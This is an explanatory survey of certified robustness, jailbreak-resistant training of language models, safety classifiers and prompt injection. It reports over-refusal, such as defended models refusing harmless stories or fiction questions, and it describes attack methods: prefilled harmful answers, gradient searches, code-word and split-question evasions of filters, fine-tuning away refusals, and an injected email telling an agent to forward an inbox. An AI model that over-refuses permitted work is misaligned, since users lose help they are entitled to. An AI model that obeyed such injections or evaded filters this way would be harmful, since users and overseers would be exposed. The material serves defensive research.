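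Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on x by placing straight lines above and below its value. In the example, h₁ equals x + 1, and h₂ is never above (x + 1)/2. The score is therefore at least (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5, so the proof needs no split. The lines fit less closely in deeper networks, so the best verifiers combine them with branch and bound. These verifiers calculate bounds for a case, set it aside if the bounds prove it safe, and otherwise split it further.

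A developer can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, computed the training loss from the worst scores the intervals allow. Interval bounds can be very weak on ordinary networks, but they became tight on networks trained this way. Melis and colleagues explain that such training lowers accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowers it less but produces networks that are hard to verify. The leading methods therefore combine the two. Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds gives worse results than training with loose intervals, perhaps because the tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

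Another approach limits how quickly the output can change. If a change of L2 size d can move the score by at most K × d, then a score of s has a certified radius of |s|/K. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024 and a tiny radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters, built from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. This keeps K at 1, and a single run then gives both an answer and its certificate.

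### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verification tools must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The table shows results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound. The results are from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

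| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

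The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems the attacker could change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, and the attacker could change each input by at most 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved, partly because the designers of the transformer set had removed the easy cases. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool found a counterexample, but the designers had also removed images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

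### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

The next table compares recent certified accuracies with the best attack-tested results at the same budget, where available. Clean accuracy is in parentheses.

| Data and budget | Certified accuracy | Method | Attack-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 35.5% (57.2%) | Complete verification, in Ladner and colleagues | 73.7% (93.7%) |
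| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 62.8% (75.2%) | Smoothing, in Hedayatnia and colleagues | 87.3% (95.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 81.7% (92.7%) | Limited rate of change, in Hu and colleagues | – |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 64% (79%) | Smoothing, in Hedayatnia and colleagues | – |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 22.4% (41.0%) | Limited rate of change, in Hu and colleagues | – |

These figures may not all be records. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks with a newer training method. An older smoothing method reached 63.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5. The attack-tested figure of 87.3% that Bunzel lists comes from a MeanSparse network, so it may be too high.

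At 8/255, most of the gap between certified and attack-tested accuracy comes from differences between the networks. When Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the certified network, it timed out on only 134 of the 10,000 test images, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy from 35.5% to at most 36.8%. The certified network is much less accurate than attack-tested networks even without an attack, because its training favoured functions that are easy to bound. Unfinished proofs matter more for a wider network trained for a budget of 2/255. It had 1,433 timeouts, so its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

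### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies only to its own norm and budget. A small rotation can change many pixels by large amounts, so a proof about small pixel changes can easily fail to cover it. Converting a certificate from one norm to another also weakens it substantially when there are many input values. To cover every L∞ change of up to 8/255, a smoothed classifier needs an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values. The best ImageNet result from Hedayatnia and colleagues had already fallen to 29% at a radius of 3.

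Cohen and colleagues reply that larger photographs can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger version can tolerate four times the noise. This argument depends on neighbouring pixels containing much the same information, so it helps less when the extra inputs are independent.

*Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security, points out that an image someone has already attacked can also have a certificate, so a user who sees only that image cannot tell from the certificate whether it is clean. This objection is strongest when the attacker's change may exceed the certified radius. If the radius is larger than the largest change the attacker can make, the original image also lies within it and must receive the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate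 proves only that changes within the radius cannot alter it.

Certification by smoothing is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting from 100 noisy copies without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force it to abstain, even inside the certified radius, by making the vote nearly tied. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, so the certificate holds only if the approximation is accurate enough.

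Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and may round differently depending on the order of operations. If two scores are almost equal, this rounding can change the answer. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed counterexamples to violate the input limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues began requiring inputs to satisfy the limits exactly. They still accept an error of up to 0.0001 in the outputs, but no longer penalise a tool's proof because another tool found a counterexample that relies on this error.

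Developers can account for rounding error in the proof, but this weakens the guarantee and sometimes makes it impossible. The certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) rejects a network if the number of inputs to any layer times the largest relative rounding error is 1 or more. In 16-bit arithmetic, this error is 1/2,048. For a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, the product is 1.5, so the certifier rejects it.

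Verification software can also contain ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition's main track, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one.

### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify because an attacker changes whole tokens instead of adjusting numbers slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 12 trillion ways to replace two tokens in a 100-token prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, so a verifier that can only query the model cannot check them all. The verifier needs a set of inputs with enough structure to analyse as a group.

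One solution is to adapt smoothing to tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly remove tokens from the rest and combine the model's answers over many versions. Suppose each version keeps 10 tokens out of 100 and an attacker has replaced five. About 58% of versions contain none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can change the model's answer to at most 42% of them. If the model refuses more than 92% of versions of the original prompt, it will still refuse a majority after the attack.

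A model may not understand a request when most of its words are missing, so Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3, an open-weight language model, to work with incomplete text. Gradient-based attacks then succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%. The model scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter individual characters. However, the 1.2% was measured on particular attacks, and the certificate covers only a limited number of token changes in the part of the prompt that an attacker can edit.

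Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then has only a small probability of success. Defenders have to estimate that probability from known attacks, and an attacker could look for wording that survives random edits. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses synonym substitutions. It groups the altered texts by meaning and discards unsuitable ones, which gives larger certified bounds with less computation than earlier methods.

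Bound propagation has so far covered only small parts of language systems. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. This is far from a proof about the text the model writes. VNN-COMP includes two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one for medical questions and one that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box around the lists for several rewordings of that sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples in 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof does not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

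Attackers can also use inputs that these certificates don't cover. Rewriting a request from scratch can change nearly every token, and a conversation can lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites findings that such conversations raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points. For agents, developers can instead prove limits on the actions the surrounding software permits, whatever text the model produces.

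## Training language models to withstand jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Certificates cover few such prompts. Developers put separate safety classifiers around the model, and they also use further training to try to make the model itself harder to jailbreak. Several of these training methods adapt the min-max approach from image classifiers, although the problem is considerably different for text.

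A prompt consists of whole tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it gradually by following a gradient. Gradient-search attacks instead use the gradient of the loss to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on each candidate. There is also no norm that separates small changes in meaning from large ones. Adding "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every token and keep the meaning. Jailbreakers don't need to keep changes small, because they write the whole prompt. Researchers therefore usually describe the threat by the kind of attacker, such as a gradient search, a second language model that keeps rewriting the request, or a human tester.

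It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has worked. An image classifier fails when its label is wrong, but whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgment, and the judge is usually another language model that makes mistakes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the attacks its judge counted as successes had failed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success, while model size did not predict robustness. Developers' own figures for jailbreak resistance are hard to compare for the same reason. If one company reports an attack success rate of 2% and another reports 5%, the difference is weak evidence of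 which model is safer unless both used the same requests, attackers and judge.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. The reason this can look safe is visible in the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x:

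p(h | x) = p(first token of h | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token).

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will then almost never give this answer in ordinary testing. But if an attacker gets it past the first token, it will probably continue just as it would have without the training.

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the same models before safety training, and found that their next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed mostly at the first few positions. They also tested a Llama-2 model without safety training, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Starting its answers with a short refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers to 330 test requests from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42.1%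 of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. A model that already opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

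Qi and colleagues propose training models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them. After this training, attacks that supplied the opening of an answer succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Gradient search still succeeded on 18.4% of the 330 requests, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

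Later methods try to make the model refuse even after it has started answering. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and reports that, between tokens 20 and 100, this suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at this marker distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, so the model still has information about the harm after it has failed to refuse.

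### Training on attacks that work

The most direct counterpart of adversarial training for images is to search for working attack prompts during training and teach the model to refuse them. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 18 attack methods and 33 models, introduced one such method, R2D2. It uses gradient search to find text that makes a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to make a refusal of the attacked prompt more probable and the harmful answer less probable. Another loss term, on ordinary conversations, discourages the model from refusing everything.

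The resulting R2D2 model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, resisted the attack used in its training much better than other attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that gradient search succeeded against it 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary Mistral chat model. An attack that used a second language model still succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, and the ordinary model scored 7.6.

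It also refused many harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave the model 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful training data, and it answered only 42.5%. It refused when ordered to tell a story but agreed when asked politely. It had apparently learned to refuse requests for their grammatical style as well as for harmful content. Standard knowledge tests had missed this because they leave out the formatting that marks a conversation with a user.

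Training against more varied attacks helps, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *CHASE* (2026) trains a second model by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, then trains the defender on the rewrites. This gave broader protection than training on fixed attack templates, but the defender refused more than 70% of harmless prompts in categories such as figurative language and questions about fictional characters' privacy. *CHASE* defends these refusals as a trade-off for blocking fictional framings, which many jailbreaks use. The trade-off may suit a narrow business tool, but refusing such prompts would be a serious fault in a writing assistant.

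Training may not always require attack prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, almost the same as when its training included jailbreaks. With either training set, it wrongly refused about 10% of the prompts in an over-refusal test.

### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Searching for attack prompts is slow. Each one in R2D2 takes about 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model turns its input tokens. Embeddings can change gradually, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. The attacker may move each token's embedding by at most ε, even if the result matches no real token. The training objective is

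min over θ of E[−ln p(r | x + δ\*) + ln p(h | x + δ\*)] + E[−ln p(a | u)],

where δ\* is the change within the budget that makes the harmful answer h most likely. Here θ stands for the weights, x for a harmful request, r for a refusal, and u and a for an ordinary request and its answer. This differs slightly from the objective for images, because the attacker aims for one particular answer instead of the highest overall loss.

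The method needed about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, and robustness to these artificial changes carried over to many real prompts. On Mistral, attack success rates fell from 87.5% to 17.5% for gradient search but only from 90% to 77.5% for an attack that used a second model. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, answered 65% of the harmless requests after training, down from 97.5%. When trained with a variant that penalised drift from the original model, Phi-3-mini resisted all three main attacks and still answered 90% of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests per attack, so a true success rate of several per cent could easily show up as zero.

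Sheshadri and colleagues trained models against an attacker that changes the network's internal activations rather than its input. They hypothesised that activations represent more abstract features than the input does, so training against changes to them should remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. They added limited changes to the residual stream at four layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, and combined this with attacks on the embeddings. After training, gradient search succeeded 0.9% of the time, down from 19.7%, and attacks that supplied the opening of an answer succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 48.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests in their test, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

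### Rerouting harmful activations

Zou and colleagues leave the attacks out of training altogether. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the activations that accompany harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. They call the result a circuit breaker, because a model that starts a harmful answer should lose the ability to continue it. The loss has two parts:

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ × ‖b − b′‖.

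On harmful text, a is the original model's activation vector and a′ is the vector from the model in training. The first part, rerouting, pushes their cosine from 1, where they point in the same direction, towards 0, where they are at right angles and so unrelated. On ordinary text, the corresponding vectors are b and b′, and the second part keeps them close together. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both parts. The harmful examples are mostly answers with the requests removed, since a request might trigger a refusal before the harmful activations appear.

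On ten tests, including plain harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. Refusals in a sample of real user conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Protection was weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the training data, and the experiments covered only single exchanges.

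One of the ten tests attacked the input embeddings, with no limit on how much the attack could change them. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler raised both to 100% with small improvements to the same attack (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). This attack requires the weights and defeats ordinary models every time, so it doesn't show that rerouting is useless against prompts. It does show that the original success rates were low because the attack was weak. Researchers who re-tested twelve defences in 2025 had similar success against most of them.

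### What the training costs

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared several training methods on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used six kinds of attack and reran three of them against every defended model. The table averages their results over the five models. XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

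| Added training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| Attacks on activations | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Together, the trained models still answered 94% to 97% of ordinary instructions, so the training mainly increases refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, which medical and security assistants receive often. This explains how papers can report almost no over-refusal. Llama-3 with activation-space training answered 99.8% of harmless requests in the test by Sheshadri and colleagues, but a version that Coalson and Hong tested answered only 60% of XSTest prompts.

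Coalson and Hong based fail-closed training on the finding that many jailbreaks weaken the same pattern in a model's activations. They identify a direction in activation space that the model needs in order to refuse harmful requests, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, each time also removing all the earlier directions. Removing all ten from the finished Llama-3 model raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The rate reached 97% for a model trained with only the latest direction removed in each round.

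The method's advantage over activation-space training in attack success rate is small enough that it could be chance. Its better XSTest result may be partly due to the training data, which included 200 other XSTest prompts. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

### Scoring models and the transfer problem

Some language models score text instead of writing it, which makes failure easier to define. A reward model, for example, scores a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies reward models together with models that find and rank search results. An attack on a reward model succeeds if, for instance, a rejected answer ends up scoring higher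 than the preferred one, so nobody has to judge whether the text is harmful.

In experiments with search-ranking and reward models, training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training search-ranking models against simple edits to words and characters made them more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Combining four kinds of training worked better. For reward models, it cut the success rate of gradient-guided edits from 95.3% to 64.7% and of inserted sentences from 2.3% to 0.03%. Word swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, falling from 63.3% to 62.9%.

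The more robust reward models also produced slightly better chatbots. A language-model judge compared answers from a chatbot trained with one of them and a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model. It preferred the first chatbot's answers in about 46% of comparisons and the second's in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The first chatbot also changed less during training, which suggests less reward hacking.

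### Open weights and further training

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and this can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Training on an ordinary summarising task also raised the rate to 23.4%, so safeguards can weaken by accident.

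A company that lets customers train a model on its servers can limit the damage from harmful training data by choosing the loss function. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists changes to the first five tokens of the model's responses. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with the usual one. Someone who has the weights can still train with the usual loss.

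*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most damaging settings of each. It scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. Harmful compliance reached at least 0.74 in every model, including versions with circuit breakers and activation-space training. A method called TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst compliance score by 0.12, but it also cut the knowledge and reasoning score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In limited tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to tamper with.

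Some defences helped against weaker attacks. Booster, as tuned by Hossain and colleagues, cut the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker had only 64 training steps and little harmful data. Booster had almost no effect on a full-strength attack. Papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

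Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so refusals still prevent some casual misuse. Determined attackers are the greater concern, and they may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model could leave attackers less to recover, but Hossain and colleagues did not test that approach. Developers seldom publish tests of deliberate tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported a pre-release test in which it trained the model for harmful purposes.

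## Filters and permissions around a language model

Further training makes jailbreaks harder but does not stop all of them, so developers also build defences that still work after an attacker has fooled the model. Filters are separate classifiers that read a conversation and block harmful text. They protect only models that a developer runs on its own servers, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Permission systems limit what an AI agent can do, whatever text it has read. They mainly defend against attackers who hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads for its user.

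### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters they built for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. Someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful. As a simplified illustration, suppose a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

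Sharma and colleagues trained the filters as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals.
2. Have a language model without refusal training write questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and have a language model invent further attacks.
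4. Fine-tune one language model to classify users' inputs and another to classify the chatbot's outputs. Add harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms.

When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

A chatbot displays its answer as it writes, so the output classifier has to classify unfinished text. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. One mistakenly high estimate in a thousand tokens is enough to cut off a harmless answer. To discourage such mistakes, training starts by penalizing errors in the estimate at each token and gradually switches to penalizing errors in the highest estimate so far.

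Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten target questions. About 183 participants were active, and the researchers estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards, and none answered more than five with detail similar to that model's.

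In many of the most successful reports, participants exploited the grading more than the filter. They reworded questions to sound harmless, or obtained long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype was far too strict for public use because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical system to block chemical-weapons questions. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the filters increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. But the paid participants never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of attacks are evidence only about the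 prototype.

### Reading the question with the answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and ask the chatbot to reassemble them. They could also have the chatbot answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. An output classifier that never sees the question may not recognise such an answer as harmful.

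These tricks also make the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. This difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that damage the answers less.

An exchange classifier reads a chatbot's answer together with the conversation that led to it, and keeps checking the answer as the chatbot writes. This made disguised questions and answers easier to detect, but it cost about 50% more to run than the older filters because a larger model had to read every output.

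### Rare harms and false alarms

A filter for weapons questions is meant to detect something very rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, about half of those flagged by the same filter would be harmful.

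A developer's reasonable response to a flag depends on this calculation. Blocking one harmless answer in a thousand may be acceptable, but closing an account after one flag would punish about 105 innocent users for every harmful one. Repeated flags are better evidence. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of detection, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one request through, but would trigger nine or ten flags on average. An ordinary user would rarely trigger two. Independence is unrealistic for some users, such as a chemist or virologist who may set off the same false alarm every day. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

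A two-stage filter reduces the computation spent on checking harmless traffic. In the example, suppose a classifier that uses little compute sends 5.5% of conversations to a more accurate one that uses more. The second classifier then processes 550,000 conversations instead of 10 million. The first can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. Even if the second classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 of the conversations it receives, the overall false-alarm rate is still 0.1%. However, the second classifier cannot catch anything the first one misses. If the first misses 10 of the 100 harmful conversations, the system can catch at most 90.

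Cunningham and colleagues built two systems of this kind. In the first, a small language model screened every conversation and passed about 10% of traffic to a second model three times its size. Because the small model ran on every conversation, it still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. In the second system, they replaced the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the chatbot has already computed, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

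The table compares these systems with the older design. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Compute figures are relative to the older filters.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
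| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is very large, though some of it came from more efficient models. The evidence on security is weaker because the tests found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is better evidence of an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

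Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the normal detail. Participants in the paid programme for the earlier two-stage system found none either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no such jailbreak therefore does not rule out a successful attack by a better-equipped team.

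Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The new architecture explains little of that difference, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### Layered filters on small open models

A smaller operator may lack the resources to train classifiers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence that needs no training. The defence puts markers around the user's message and adds an instruction to treat the marked text as data, along with a reminder about safety. The same model then reviews its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it looks harmful.

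The defence cut the success rate of fixed attack prompts against Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 9.7%. When the attacker was a second language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times, attacks still succeeded on 45.0% of harmful tasks, compared with 74.3% without the defence. This attacker was fairly weak, with 7 billion parameters and no access to Qwen's weights, although it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. The people who attacked Anthropic's filters had far more time and skill, so 45.0% is a poor result by comparison. The defence also raised the rate of wrongful refusals on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6%.

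In an earlier version of this defence, Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier as a first stage to decide which prompts needed protection, so that harmless users would not face extra refusals. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the threshold of their first language-model stage low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. OpenAI uses a broader first stage that checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, so an attacker would have to disguise the topic as well as the intent.

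### Filters in commercial use

A filter can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one, and a malicious user gets less help.

Anthropic also set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, blocking more borderline requests to miss fewer harmful ones. This hindered biologists. In August 2026, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still restricting work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

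Filters can also determine when a company releases a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. In November 2026, he disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A more capable model needs a better filter because each harmful request that gets through can do more damage.

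The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company wanted this time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection works against a user who has no harmful intent. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an unknown address. If the agent has permission to send email and follows the instruction, the attacker gets the inbox without talking to the agent.

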